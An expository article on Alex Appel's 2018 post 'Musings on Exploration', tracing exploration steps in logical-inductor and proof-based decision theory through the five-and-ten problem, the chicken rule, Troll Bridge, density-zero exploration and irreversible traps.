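# "Musings on Exploration" and exploration steps in logical-inductor decision theory

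## The five-and-ten problem: why these agents were given exploration steps

*Musings on Exploration* is a short forum post on decision theory that Alex Appel, writing as Diffractor, published on 3 April 2018. It is about idealised agents that make decisions using a logical inductor, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and refines them as it computes. Such an agent ordinarily takes whichever action has the highest expected utility. The standard versions also have an exploration step, a rule that sometimes makes the agent take an action for a reason other than its estimated value, and Appel asks whether they should have one.

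Appel marked the post "polemical" and "plausibly flawed in some places". Appel thinks exploration steps are bad, mainly because some mistakes are permanent and an agent that explores forever will eventually make one, but considers Troll Bridge, a puzzle in which a troll punishes the agent for exploring, a bad argument against them. In Appel's view, an agent should explore when it expects the information to be worth what it gives up, not because its program requires it.

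Whether that is right depends a good deal on why researchers added the exploration step. They did so to fix one specific failure, which appears in a choice between a five-dollar note and a ten-dollar note.

### A market in mathematical sentences

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) is about how to reason well about facts that a reasoner could work out but has not yet had time to. Standard probability theory does not allow uncertainty about such facts, because it requires probability 1 for anything that follows from what the reasoner already knows. A perfect Bayesian therefore has to be as sure of the 87,653rd digit of π as of 1 + 1 = 2.

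Logical induction models a reasoner as a market. Every sentence has a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true, and the share's price on day n is the reasoner's probability for the sentence on that day. A deductive process publishes a longer list of proved theorems each day. Traders buy and sell at the posted prices. A trader is a betting strategy that an efficient program can generate, and its orders must vary continuously with the prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay bounded while its possible gains grow without limit, counting every outcome that the published theorems still leave open. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader can exploit.

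"Logical Induction" proves that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Roughly, its algorithm combines a growing list of traders into one and each day finds prices at which this combined trader would neither buy nor sell.

The definition implies that if an efficient program could spot a pattern in a series of sentences, the prices come to reflect it, often long before the proofs are found. If the truth values look random to every efficient program, the prices settle on the right frequency. The market's prices for sentences about its own current prices also become accurate. These properties hold only in the long run, and they hold because someone could otherwise make money from the wrong prices. The definition doesn't guarantee that a price will be accurate when nobody could profit from its being wrong.

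Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where all five authors worked, had a use for such a reasoner. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain it with two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside, and the game is a function from his button presses to what he sees on the screen. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. Her decision is a fact about that world, which may also contain copies of her or good predictions of her. A program that knows its own source code is in Emmy's position, because its output is a mathematical fact to which a logical inductor can assign a probability. Demski and Garrabrant care about this case because it shows how unclear the phrase "the consequences of an action" is, even when the agent knows everything else. They are not worried that future machines will be misled by deductions about their own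 behaviour.

### Taking the five forever

On 17 April 2017 Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, gave the choice between the two notes a precise form. There is one agent for each round n. Aₙ is its output, either 5 or 10, and its utility is Uₙ = Aₙ/10, so the five is worth 0.5 and the ten is worth 1. The agent asks the logical inductor for two conditional expectations and compares them:

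```
Aₙ = 5    if  E(Uₙ | Aₙ = 5) > E(Uₙ | Aₙ = 10)
     10   otherwise
```

Garrabrant showed that there is a logical inductor for which Aₙ tends to 5, so one cannot prove in general that Aₙ tends to 10, as one would like to.

The trick relies on conditional bets, which a trader can assemble from ordinary shares. Let q be the market's conditional price for W given C. To bet against W on the condition C, the trader sells one share of "W and C" and buys q shares of C. By definition, q is the price of a share of "W and C" divided by the price of a share of C, so the package costs nothing. If C is false, all the shares are worthless and the trader neither gains nor loses. If C is true, the trader gains q if W is false and loses 1 − q if W is true. The same construction works for utilities between 0 and 1.

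Now take a logical inductor in which a single trader starts with most of the wealth. Appel calls this an enforcing trader. A round goes like this:

1. The trader spends its wealth on conditional bets that push E(Uₙ | Aₙ = 5) to about 0.5 and E(Uₙ | Aₙ = 10) to about 0. No other trader is rich enough to push back much.
2. The agent compares 0.5 with 0 and takes the five.
3. The bets conditional on the five settle. They were accurate, so the trader loses nothing on them.
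4. The bets conditional on the ten lapse, because the agent did not take the ten.
5. The trader enters the next round as rich as before and does it again.

A rival trader who knows perfectly well that the ten is worth 1 can buy the underpriced conditional bets every day, and every day they lapse. Nobody profits from the error, so the market still meets the definition of a logical inductor. (Garrabrant assumes that the deductive process works out Aₙ and Uₙ before the next round. If it is slower than that, the trader can play the same trick on a sparser set of rounds.)

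The result is that at least one logical inductor behaves this way, though a typical one might not. In a comment on the post, William_S asked whether the rich trader is representative of the underlying difficulty. Sam Eisenstat replied that the dynamics of logical inductors are hard to analyse precisely, so people tend to consider worst cases. He expected problems found this way to correspond to real ones in very capable agents, though he called that a difficult question. William_S also suggested adding traders who keep the market's probability for every action above some minimum. Eisenstat answered that the rich trader would lose no money from this, because its bets are cancelled whenever the agent declines the ten, whatever probability the market gave to taking it. He said the agent would have to take the ten sometimes to bankrupt that trader.

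### Exploring at a fixed rate

That is ε-exploration. Garrabrant's repaired agent has two new clauses at the top, with ε some small number:

```
Aₙ = 5    if  Pₙ(Aₙ = 5)  < ε
     10   if  Pₙ(Aₙ = 10) < ε
     5    if  E(Uₙ | Aₙ = 5) > E(Uₙ | Aₙ = 10)
     10   otherwise
```

The agent gets its randomness by acting against its own prediction, not by tossing a coin. A simpler program that works the same way goes left if the market's probability that it goes left is below one half, and right otherwise. If the price of "left" were clearly below 50 cents on infinitely many rounds, the program would go left on each of them, and a trader who bought "left" would at least double the stake every time. A logical inductor rules that out, and the reverse argument rules out prices clearly above 50 cents on infinitely many rounds. So the price tends to one half, and the program's choices look like coin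 tosses to every efficient trader. With a threshold of p instead of one half, the program goes left with frequency p. Garrabrant and colleagues had already found the same circularity in a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A stable price can exist there because they restrict traders to continuous strategies.

In the five-and-ten agent, the threshold is ε. While the enforcing trader holds the ten's estimate near 0, the agent prefers the five, and the market's probability for the ten drifts down towards ε. It cannot stay below ε, because a price below ε makes the agent take the ten, and anyone who bought that share cheaply collects a dollar. The agent therefore takes the ten in roughly a fraction ε of rounds, and no efficient trader can predict which ones. Each time, the bets conditional on the ten settle at a utility of 1, and the enforcing trader, which sold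 them for almost nothing, loses money. Once these losses leave it too poor to hold the estimate down, the estimate rises to 1 and the agent switches to the ten.

From then on, the agent takes the five only as exploration. With ε = 0.01, its average utility is about 0.995, compared with 0.5 under the enforcing trader. Garrabrant claims that the lower density of taking the five is at most ε, which is slightly weaker than saying that the agent takes it on at most an ε share of rounds. The running share of fives repeatedly returns to about ε or less, but it may rise higher in between, since choices that no efficient trader can predict may still come in long runs.

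Unpredictability also matters because, as Demski and Garrabrant note, an agent that could tell it was not about to explore could treat those rounds as a different case and learn nothing about them from the rounds on which it did explore. Aₙ is a new program each round, so its evidence about the ten comes from rounds on which earlier, simpler versions of the agent took it.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) still requires a rational bounded agent to test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often. Garrabrant had doubts about ε-exploration from the start, because a bad action taken with probability ε could be a disaster, and because an action taken to explore may differ from the same action taken by choice, especially in how well others can predict it.

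### The chicken rule

Proof-based agents, which act on what they can prove instead of on market prices, had the same problem years earlier. Demski and Garrabrant describe one that searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if the agent outputs 5, the utility is x, and if it outputs 10, the utility is y". If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. The actual utility equals the number the agent outputs, yet if the search runs long enough, the agent always takes the five, even though the ten would give it more utility.

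The problem arises from Löb's theorem, by which a formal system that proves "if P is provable, then P" also proves P. Let P be the sentence "if the agent outputs 5 the utility is 5, and if it outputs 10 the utility is 0". Suppose P had a proof. The agent would find it and output 5. P would then be true, the first half because taking the five gives a utility of 5, and the second half because an "if" statement with a false condition is true. The formal system can prove each of these steps, so it proves "if P is provable, then P". By Löb's theorem it then proves P, and the agent finds the proof and takes the five. Here too, a false belief about the ten keeps the agent from ever testing that belief.

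The repair for proof-based agents is the chicken rule. Vladimir Slepnev published an early version in December 2011, under the name cousin_it, in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. UDT is updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have committed to beforehand, and the oracle is an imaginary device that tells the agent at once whether a proof exists. With S for the formal system, the algorithm is:

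1. If S proves that the agent does not take some action, take that action. (Slepnev calls this playing chicken with the universe.)
2. For each action, find a utility that S proves would follow from it.
3. Take the action with the highest utility found.

Slepnev applied this to Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills boxes with money according to what it expects the agent to do, but the argument also applies to the two notes. S proves from the universe's source code that outputting 10 yields 10. If S also proved the spurious claim that outputting 10 yields 0, it could combine the two to prove that the agent does not output 10. The agent's first step would then make it output 10, so S would have proved something false. Therefore, as long as S proves only truths, it cannot prove the spurious claim. Vladimir Nesov, who shares credit for the idea, wrote in the comments that he had arrived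 at the rule that April, phrased as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity".

If S is sound, the rule never fires, which is why Appel calls exploration implicit in proof-based agents and explicit in those that use a logical inductor. S cannot prove its own soundness, so its axioms also hold in some strange mathematical structures where a "proof" exists that the agent refuses the ten, but the agent takes it anyway. Because these structures exist, the supposition "the agent takes the ten" never contradicts the axioms. Some later versions of the agent have no written rule and look for proofs of the best outcomes first. A proof that the agent will not take an action would make every claim about that action's results provable, including the claim that it leads to the best outcome, so the agent would take it.

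Both repairs let an agent evaluate an action by conditioning on having taken it, as evidential decision theory requires. Some uncertainty about its own action makes this conditional well defined, but does not make it sensible. Appel objects that a conditional is still not a counterfactual, since what the agent should expect on learning that it took an action can differ from what would happen if it took it. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that almost always takes the left path and could go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Given that it went right, it is probably broken and bad things probably follow, but that is no reason to think the right-hand path is worse.

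### Rare actions and bad estimates

Appel says that giving every action a probability above zero does not end the difficulty, because estimates conditional on an unlikely event are generally worse than estimates conditional on a likely one. The support for this comes from Kosoy (2016), *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, which presents a separate theory of probabilities for mathematical questions. In that theory, an efficient algorithm is an optimal estimator if no other efficient algorithm can improve on its average squared error by more than a vanishing amount.

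Kosoy's theorem applies the usual formula for a conditional expectation to optimal estimators. It uses one optimal estimator for whether the condition holds and another for a quantity that equals the utility when the condition holds and 0 when it does not. Dividing the second by the first and limiting the result to the possible range gives an optimal estimator for the conditional expectation, but its error bound is larger than the original bound by a factor of one over the probability of the condition.

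For example, suppose the agent takes the ten with probability 0.001. The ten is worth 1, so the correct joint value is 0.001. If the estimate is 0.0005 instead, dividing by 0.001 gives a conditional estimate of 0.5 rather than 1, and the ten looks only as good as the five. The division has multiplied the error by a thousand. If the agent took the ten half the time, the same error would change the conditional estimate by only 0.001.

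A small ε therefore reduces what the agent loses by exploring but makes what it learns from exploring unreliable. How much this counts against exploration steps is less clear than Appel suggests. The theorem gives only an upper bound, so the error may not actually grow as ε shrinks, and it applies to Kosoy's estimators, not logical inductors. If ε is fixed, the factor is also constant, so it doesn't weaken a guarantee about the limit. The objection is stronger at any finite time, and for agents whose exploration rate shrinks over the rounds.

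### Whether the toy problem needs exploration

Slepnev objected in a comment on Garrabrant's post, pointing out that an agent can solve five-and-ten with a halting oracle, or in the corresponding modal logic, without even an explicit chicken rule. To him, this suggested that the problem came from the approximation rather than from what was being approximated.

Eisenstat agreed about the example. Suppose the logical inductor gives probability 1 to whatever the deductive process has proved, and keeps its prices consistent with propositional logic. "If Aₙ = 10 then Uₙ = 1" has a one-line proof from the definition of the utility. Once the market gives that sentence probability 1, it must give probability 0 to the agent taking the ten and getting anything else. As long as taking the ten has positive probability, its conditional value is then 1, and an enforcing trader can't change that value,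 however much money it has.

But he said five-and-ten was only an illustration. He was interested in cases where the agent cannot prove each action's payoff, at least with the computing power it has, and must generalise from experience instead. A payoff might depend on a computation too long to run, or on what another agent of similar power will do. In these cases no theorem fixes the market's price for an untried action, and the market has no record to generalise from unless the agent or some simpler version of it has taken that action.

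## Troll Bridge: an environment that punishes exploration

Past trials are a good guide only if an action turns out the same way when the agent explores as when it chooses, and in Troll Bridge it doesn't. The agent wants to cross a bridge with a troll underneath. Staying put is worth 0.5 and crossing safely is worth 1, but if the agent crosses because its exploration step fired, the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. *Musings on Exploration* uses these payoffs, as does *Passing Troll Bridge*, which Appel posted five weeks earlier, on 25 February 2018.

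### Two habits that confirm themselves

Suppose an agent learns from experience and does no logical reasoning. It keeps an average of its past rewards from crossing, compares that average with 0.5, and takes the better option. On a fraction ε of rounds, it explores instead by tossing a coin to decide whether to cross.

Suppose the agent currently prefers to cross. It crosses by choice on 1 − ε of all rounds and by exploration on ε/2 of them, so its average payoff from crossing is

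```
(1 − ε) / (1 − ε/2)
```

With ε = 0.01 this is about 0.995. Roughly one crossing in 200 ends in an explosion, which is too few to make the agent stop crossing. If the agent instead prefers to stay, every crossing is exploratory, so the average payoff from crossing is 0 and the agent keeps staying. The average payoff over all rounds is about 0.99 for the crosser and about 0.50 for the stayer, and neither ever sees evidence that the other choice is better.

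Starting beliefs and early luck decide which habit the agent falls into. If it begins with an estimate of 0.9 for crossing, but gives that estimate only the weight of one past crossing, a single early explosion takes the estimate down to 0.45 and the agent never chooses to cross again. If the starting estimate has the weight of ten crossings, the same explosion takes it down to about 0.82, and the agent carries on. (Garrabrant's version of ε-exploration never forces a crossing on an agent that usually crosses, so that agent sees no explosions at all.)

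The stayer's figure of 0 accurately summarizes its data on what happens when it goes onto the bridge as an exploration step, but the stayer uses that figure to predict what would happen if it crossed by choice.

### Appel's charge of unfairness

Appel thinks this proves too much to be a good argument against exploration steps, because a suitable troll can defeat almost any agent that has to learn. To support this, Appel went through Wikipedia's list of algorithms for the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide plays between trying out slot machines with unknown payouts and using the best one found so far.

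- Some algorithms explore at random. The troll blows up the bridge whenever the algorithm randomises.
- One algorithm overestimates actions it has not tried, and also returns to neglected actions at a roughly logarithmic rate. If it starts out with a serious underestimate of crossing, a troll that watches for those forced returns can keep it on its own side for good.
- Others score each action by its expected reward plus a bonus for what the agent would learn from it. The troll blows up the bridge when the bonus for crossing is above some threshold.

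Appel would not be surprised if a person also failed against a troll that reacts when they think of doing something unusual to see what happens.

The case of the bonus matters most here because Appel recommends replacing exploration steps with exploring when the information is valuable enough to justify it. A troll can punish that policy too, so Troll Bridge gives no reason to prefer it to a fixed exploration rate. Appel also objects more generally that randomised trials are a large part of how anyone learns what causes what, so nobody should expect to perform well in an environment designed to spoil them.

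Appel allowed one exception, Thompson sampling. The agent picks a hypothesis about the world at random, weighted by how probable it thinks each one is, and acts as if that hypothesis were true. A commenter objected that this still randomises, only over beliefs rather than actions, so a troll can target it. Appel replied that the original troll needs an agent that can cross for two separate reasons, either because crossing looks best or because an exploration step fired, and that Thompson sampling has no such split. But Appel conceded that a troll could blow up the bridge whenever the agent crossed without ranking crossing highest. This removes the exception but supports the main argument, since a troll can then target every algorithm on the list.

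### The argument from Löb's theorem

In a harder version, the agent refuses to cross whatever it believed at the start. Abram Demski gave the standard account in *Troll Bridge* (2019), and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. Eisenstat's original example, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, doesn't involve a bridge. Eisenstat aimed it at a proposal from a MIRI workshop that the lengths of proofs could show which statements are real counterfactual consequences of an action. According to *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*, this proposal was nicknamed the "trolljecture".

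In Demski's version the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". For a proof-based agent, the dumb reason is unsound logic. The agent reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and the payoffs are:

```
U = −10   if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent
    +10   if the agent crosses and PA is consistent
      0   if the agent does not cross
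```

The agent takes the action for which it can prove the highest utility, and stays if it finds no proof. Let B be the sentence "if the agent crosses, U = −10". The proof is as follows.

1. Suppose PA proves B.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. Given how the agent works, it crosses only if PA proves that crossing yields +10, or proves that crossing yields 0.
4. PA then proves that crossing yields two different utilities, and so proves that the agent does not cross.
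5. From this it follows in PA that crossing yields anything at all, including +10. PA can verify that a proof of this exists, and that the agent crosses if there is one. So PA also proves that the agent crosses, and is inconsistent.
6. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and U = −10.
7. Dropping the supposition that the agent crosses leaves this: if PA proves B, then B is true.
8. All of this reasoning can be carried out inside PA. By Löb's theorem, PA proves B.
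9. The agent finds the proof of B and a proof that staying yields 0. Unless PA really is inconsistent, it finds nothing better, and it stays.

Demski's write-up of this first case first assumes that the agent crosses, then applies Löb's theorem under that assumption. A commenter pointed out that this is not valid in general. The order above, which Demski uses for the other agents, avoids the problem. A commenter on *Pitfalls with Proofs*, a 2022 retelling, objected that no consistent system as strong as PA can prove "if P is provable, then P". Such a system cannot prove this for every P, but it can prove it for a particular P, provided that it also proves P.

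The commenter who questioned the order of the steps also noticed that the argument fails if the agent crosses by default when it finds no proofs. Demski responds by changing the troll so that it also blows up the bridge when the agent reaches its default. The agent no longer seems to think that it controls the consistency of arithmetic, but it still concludes that the bridge will blow up if it crosses.

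A proof-based agent has a defensible reason not to cross. The bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem PA cannot prove that it is. Demski is bothered that the agent ends up sure the bridge would explode, rather than uncertain. Eisenstat locates the problem in step 3 here, the inference from the agent's action to the proof search that must have caused it. Reasoning from effect to cause this way is valid logic, but it is a poor way to find out what would happen if the agent crossed.

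### Agents that weigh risks

An agent that works with probabilities ought to do better, since it could treat the inconsistency of its logic as a small risk worth taking. Demski's probabilistic agent gives probability 0 to anything its logic refutes. Its chicken rule makes it cross if it assigns probability 0 to crossing. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility, and stays if the expected utilities are equal. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

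Let B be the statement that crossing yields −10. Suppose B is provable and the agent crosses. The proof fixes the expected utility of crossing at −10, against 0 for staying, so the agent can't have crossed because crossing looked better. The chicken rule must have fired, so the bridge explodes. This again shows that if B is provable, then B is true. By Löb's theorem, B is therefore provable, and the agent stays.

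Demski notes that the agent would refuse to cross even if the penalty for an explosion were 0.000001 rather than 10. With a penalty that small, crossing would have an expected value of about 9.9 if the agent thought the chance of an explosion was one in a hundred. It refuses because the proof has made it certain that the bridge would explode.

To extend the argument to agents that explore, Demski sets out four rules, each a small change from the one before:

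- **A.** If the agent proves that it will not take an action, it takes it.
- **B.** If the agent's probability for an action is 0, it takes it.
- **C.** If the agent's probability for an action is below ε, it takes it.
- **D.** With probability ε, the agent takes the action at random.

Rules A and B coincide if the agent gives probability 0 to exactly what it can refute. Rule C, which Garrabrant's five-and-ten agent uses, treats rare actions like impossible ones. Rule D takes its randomness from outside the agent. Demski argues that if crossing under rule A is crossing for a dumb reason, so is crossing under rule D, and the troll should punish both. The rules differ in practice because A and B never fire if the logic is sound, whereas C and D fire regularly, and under D some bridges actually explode.

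The exploring agent plays many rounds, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses by exploration or if PA is inconsistent. Suppose there is a proof that crossing yields −10 on some round, and the agent crosses on that round. It knew that staying was better, so it was either exploring or following the chicken rule, and in both cases the bridge explodes. By Löb's theorem, crossing therefore provably yields −10, so the agent stays unless it is exploring. With ε = 0.01, an agent that crossed whenever it was not exploring would average about 9.85 a round.

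Demski says that an agent using a logical inductor fails in an even more frustrating way. It may cross for a long time, collecting +10 and apparently learning that the bridge is safe, until it finds the Löbian proof and stops. Demski omits the proof for this case, calling it a little more complicated.

*Passing Troll Bridge* examined this question earlier and is more tentative. Appel concluded that a logical inductor whose prices jump to 1 as soon as a sentence is proved probably ends up refusing to cross, and that the standard construction appears able to end up refusing too, because of a loophole in its budgets. The construction scales down any trade that could lose more than the trader can afford, but buying a proved sentence cannot lose money in any world still considered possible. A trader with a tiny budget can therefore wait for a proof, place the largest bet it has time to write down,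 and outweigh all the other traders. If a proof that crossing leads to an explosion ever appeared, the agent would come to believe it and would cross only when exploring, which would make the proved sentence true. Appel adds that the loophole invalidates a proof that different logical inductors can settle on different notes in five-and-ten, since the trader enforcing the choice would lose control of the prices once there was a proof of what the ten pays.

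Appel also built a variant that seems to cross. It caps the number of shares a trader can move and uses a rich enforcing trader to keep the value of crossing above about 0.505. The agent would disbelieve a proof of the explosion even after seeing it, so the step from "provable" to "true" fails. The result depends on an unproved conjecture about gamblers with unequal bankrolls, and it requires that news of explosions arrive no faster than news of safe crossings. Some efficient traders can exploit the variant, so it isn't strictly a logical inductor, though Appel says that every theorem in the original paper still holds for it. Appel called the construction "horribly hacky" and expected the true solution to drop exploration steps.

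### Does the charge of unfairness still hold?

Demski agrees with Appel about agents that only learn. An agent with random exploration and no logic can get past the troll if it starts out expecting crossing to be good, and Demski sees nothing wrong with how the others react to being punished every time they try. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, which Demski posted on 9 April 2021, sets two requirements for a real Troll Bridge. The agent must refuse to cross whatever its starting beliefs, and there must still be a sense in which it could cross safely. The learning version becomes inescapable if the troll punishes any crossing that a record of safe crossings does not justify, but then no agent can ever build up that record, so the problem is impossible to solve.

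The Löbian version meets both conditions. Appel's point about randomised trials is a weak objection to it, because the chicken-rule agents do no trials and the logical-inductor agent crosses safely many times in a row before it stops crossing. These agents fail because of how they reason from a hypothetical action to its consequences.

Appel's other point, that someone can tailor a troll to any algorithm, is harder to dismiss. Demski admits that he chooses the "dumb reason" to suit the decision theory under attack, and says this is fair only if the theory's supporters should agree that the reason is bad. Some supporters of proof-based agents disagree. They think it makes perfect sense for the agent to treat its action as settling whether PA is consistent, and they call the problem unfair. Demski regards this as the crux. The commenter Gurkenglas summarized the agent's argument: if I cross,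 I must have proved that I am consistent, so I am inconsistent, so the bridge blows up.

Demski answered with the example of a chess player who sees a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves. The player reasons that only bad players endanger their queen and that a bad player would bungle the checkmate, so the sacrifice must be a mistake. Demski later conceded that a foolish-looking move can be good evidence of foolish moves to come. The reasoning is circular only when the expected later blunders are the sole reason for thinking the move foolish. Demski could then see the proof-based agent as sane, but not the probabilistic one, which has no independent reason to think that crossing is foolish and could have taken a calculated risk. That seems right, so Appel's defence covers the version in *Musings on Exploration* but not Demski's probabilistic version.

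This does not mean agents should drop the chicken rule, because without it they are open to the spurious proofs it was introduced to prevent. Demski says these proofs are much more common.

### Counterfactuals that do not come from conditionals

Appel had complained that conditionals are not counterfactuals, and Demski tried to separate the two in a 2021 proposal. Demski argues that an agent's counterfactual expectations should still equal its conditional ones, because otherwise a bookmaker can offer it bets that it will accept and that together lose money for certain. But the agent should not compute the counterfactuals from the conditionals, and the two may differ in a hypothetical case.

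An agent might start with conditional and counterfactual expectations that are both +10 for crossing and 0 for staying. The Löbian argument supposes that there is a proof that crossing yields −10. Under that supposition, the conditional expectation of crossing drops to −10, but the counterfactual one can stay at +10, so the agent may cross because crossing looks good. That is not a dumb reason, so the bridge holds. "If B is provable, then B" therefore no longer follows, so Löb's theorem does not apply and the proof never appears. In reality, the two expectations remain equal.

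It is hard to say what keeps them equal. Demski first considers a permissive theory, which mainly requires a counterfactual prediction to come true when its condition does. The theory has no chicken rule and no forced exploration. But an agent that follows it can keep false beliefs about actions it does not take. In a repeated Newcomb problem, suppose the small box always holds $1, and the big box holds $10 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take only the big box and is otherwise empty. An agent that thinks its choice cannot affect the contents takes the big box alone, gets $10, and concludes, without ever testing it, that taking both would have paid $11. A trader who knows that taking both pays $1 seems to lose money by betting on it, because bets about actions the agent does not take settle at the market's own later prices.

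Demski would prefer conditional bets that the market refunds when the condition is false, and whose prices don't change just because the condition is proved to imply the outcome. This approach gives up the usual formula for conditional probability and probably still needs the chicken rule. Demski had not constructed such bets. A commenter doubted that they would be enough, arguing that if the agent's counterfactuals come from a system X that resembles PA, the troll can blow up the bridge when X is inconsistent, and the old proof works with X in place of PA. Demski replied that X could be too weak for that, but conceded that the proposal only makes it possible for a rational agent to cross. The agent might still refuse if the initial distribution of wealth among the traders is wrong.

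Vanessa Kosoy questioned whether an agent needs to respect logic. Kosoy works on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning in which a hypothesis may only partly describe the world, and the agent should eventually do at least as well as any true hypothesis guarantees. Demski had written that infra-Bayesianism does not respect logic, in the sense of giving probability 1 to what is provable, and so does not meaningfully solve Troll Bridge. Kosoy asked for a concrete case in which an infra-Bayesian agent would fail for that reason. Demski had none, and thought it quite plausible that such an agent would get across, because it would eventually discard any hypothesis that kept it from crossing. But Demski cautioned that this would not explain what correct reasoning about the bridge looks like. Kosoy suggested studying the problem in an infra-Bayesian version of modal logic, but did not know what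 the result would be.

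## Irreversible actions: the case against exploring forever

Nothing the troll does is permanent, since the next round starts with a new bridge. Appel's main objection to exploration steps is about actions that ruin every later round. The strength of this objection depends on how rarely an agent can explore and still learn what it needs to know.

### How rarely an agent may explore

An agent that explores at a fixed rate ε keeps making deliberate mistakes at that rate forever. The obvious improvement is to lower the rate over time, and in 2017 Garrabrant worked out how fast it can fall. The scheme is called density-zero exploration because the share of rounds in which the agent explores shrinks to zero.

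Suppose the agent explores on round n with probability 2⁻ⁿ. These probabilities add up to 1, so on average the agent explores once in its whole existence. A rich enough enforcing trader can afford to lose its bets that often. If the probability is 1/n instead, the rate still falls to zero, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, and the trader eventually goes broke. The expected number of explorations grows slowly, reaching ten after about 12,000 rounds and eleven after another 21,000.

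Even this is not enough, because a trader can choose which rounds to act on. Suppose the agent's choice matters most on rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and the trader interferes only on those. The agent explores on the kth of these rounds with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so the sum of the exploration probabilities over them is again finite.

So the agent has to explore infinitely often on every infinite set of rounds that an efficient program can pick out. (No efficient trader can aim at the other sets.) Garrabrant's construction lists these sets by way of the programs that provably run in polynomial time. It gives each set X a positive weight p(X), with all the weights adding up to 1. On round n the agent explores with probability

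```
Σ p(X) · Xₙ     summed over all the sets X

where Xₙ = 1/k   if n is the kth member of X
           0     if n is not in X
```

On the kth member of X, the agent explores with probability at least p(X)/k, and these probabilities sum to infinity however small the weight is. For each set, Xₙ shrinks to zero over time, and because the weights add up to 1, the total does too. If the powers of 2 have a weight of 0.01, the agent explores on round 2²⁰ with probability at least 1 in 2,000, compared with about one in a million under the simple 1/n rule. But the guarantee is very weak at any finite time. With that weight, the terms for this set add up to 1 only after more than 10⁴³ powers of 2.

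Agents that explore by acting against their own predictions, like Garrabrant's five-and-ten agent, can also be kept from ever exploring on a very sparse set of rounds if the threshold ε simply shrinks at some rate that is quick to compute. One trader holds down the action's estimated value on those rounds, while another buys just enough shares in the action to keep its price slightly above the threshold. The shares turn out worthless, but they cost so little that the total loss is finite. This is another reason to protect every efficiently computable set of rounds separately.

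In March 2018 Appel worried that the proof of infinite exploration had a gap. The natural argument starts from the assumption that the agent stops exploring on some set of rounds. The market still prices "the agent explores" at about 1/k on the kth of these rounds, so a trader who sells that share every time makes unlimited money, which is impossible against a logical inductor. But if news of whether the agent explored arrives very late, the trader must either sell before it arrives and risk unlimited debt, or wait for each result and trade too rarely to get rich. Appel still strongly expected the exploration to happen, and later withdrew the worry. It is enough to assume that results arrive promptly on some efficiently computable subsequence of the rounds, a condition already discussed in the original work on logical induction.

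### Survival depends on the same sum

All of this assumes that a bad action harms the agent for only one round. If some action is a trap, meaning that the loss from taking it can never be reversed, then an agent that takes every action infinitely often will eventually suffer that permanent loss. The original proposal for density-zero exploration included this warning.

The conflict is easy to put in numbers for an idealised agent whose explorations are independent random draws, and for whom exploring always means stepping into the trap. If it explores with probability 1/n from round 2 onwards, its chance of surviving N rounds is

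```
(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/3) … (1 − 1/N)  =  1/2 · 2/3 · … · (N − 1)/N  =  1/N
```

If every exploration step is fatal, an agent that explores with probability 1/n in round n, starting at round 2, has a 1% chance of surviving 100 rounds, and its chance of survival tends to zero as the rounds continue. At a fixed rate of 1%, it has a 37% chance of surviving 100 rounds and about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. If it explores with probability 2⁻ⁿ from round 1, its chance of surviving forever is about 29%, or about 99.8% if it starts exploring only at round 10. But at those rates, a rich enforcing trader can avoid bankruptcy. When the exploration draws are independent, the agent has some chance of surviving forever only if the exploration probabilities have a finite sum, but it is sure to bankrupt every enforcing trader only if the sum is infinite. The agent could explore traps rarely and other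 actions often, but it would have to know in advance which actions are traps.

A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* questioned whether the agent itself has to run these risks, since it learns mostly from simpler agents' exploration. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent with a brain of size 10^1000 can simulate one with a brain of size 10^999 and see what taking the ten pays. Each agent has some chance of exploring in a way it can't recover from, but few of them will.

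Appel found this interesting but replied that the standard agents explore infinitely often anyway, so learning from others would not make them explore less. Whether that settles the matter depends on whether the agents share a world. If each round is a separate agent with its own problem, the agent on round n faces only that round's risk, which density-zero exploration makes as small as one likes. If the agents live in the same world and one of them can launch the missiles, the 1/N calculation applies to all of them together.

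### Exploring when the information is worth it

Appel says that no agent should try certain actions just to see what happens, such as launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward when near the ground, or overwriting its own source code with random bits. Appel also finds it awkward that an agent should maximise expected utility except when a special rule forbids it. Appel prefers AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) describes AIXI as the most intelligent agent possible in a certain sense, although no computer can run it.

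AIXI considers every environment that a program could generate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. It updates these weights based on what it observes and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward up to some time horizon, taking into account what it will learn along the way. It has no exploration step, so it tries something new only if it expects the information to increase its later reward by more than the reward it gives up by trying.

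Suppose a familiar action gives a reward of 0.5 each round, and an untried one has a 10% chance of giving 1 every time and otherwise gives nothing. With 100 rounds left, trying it once loses 0.4 on average in the first round and gains 0.1 × 0.5 × 99 = 4.95 afterwards, so AIXI tries it. With five rounds left, the gain is only 0.2, so AIXI doesn't. Now add a chance that the untried action is a trap, after which every action gives nothing. With 100 rounds left, AIXI tries it only if that chance is below about 9%, whereas an exploration step doesn't take the rewards, the rounds left or the chance of a trap into account.

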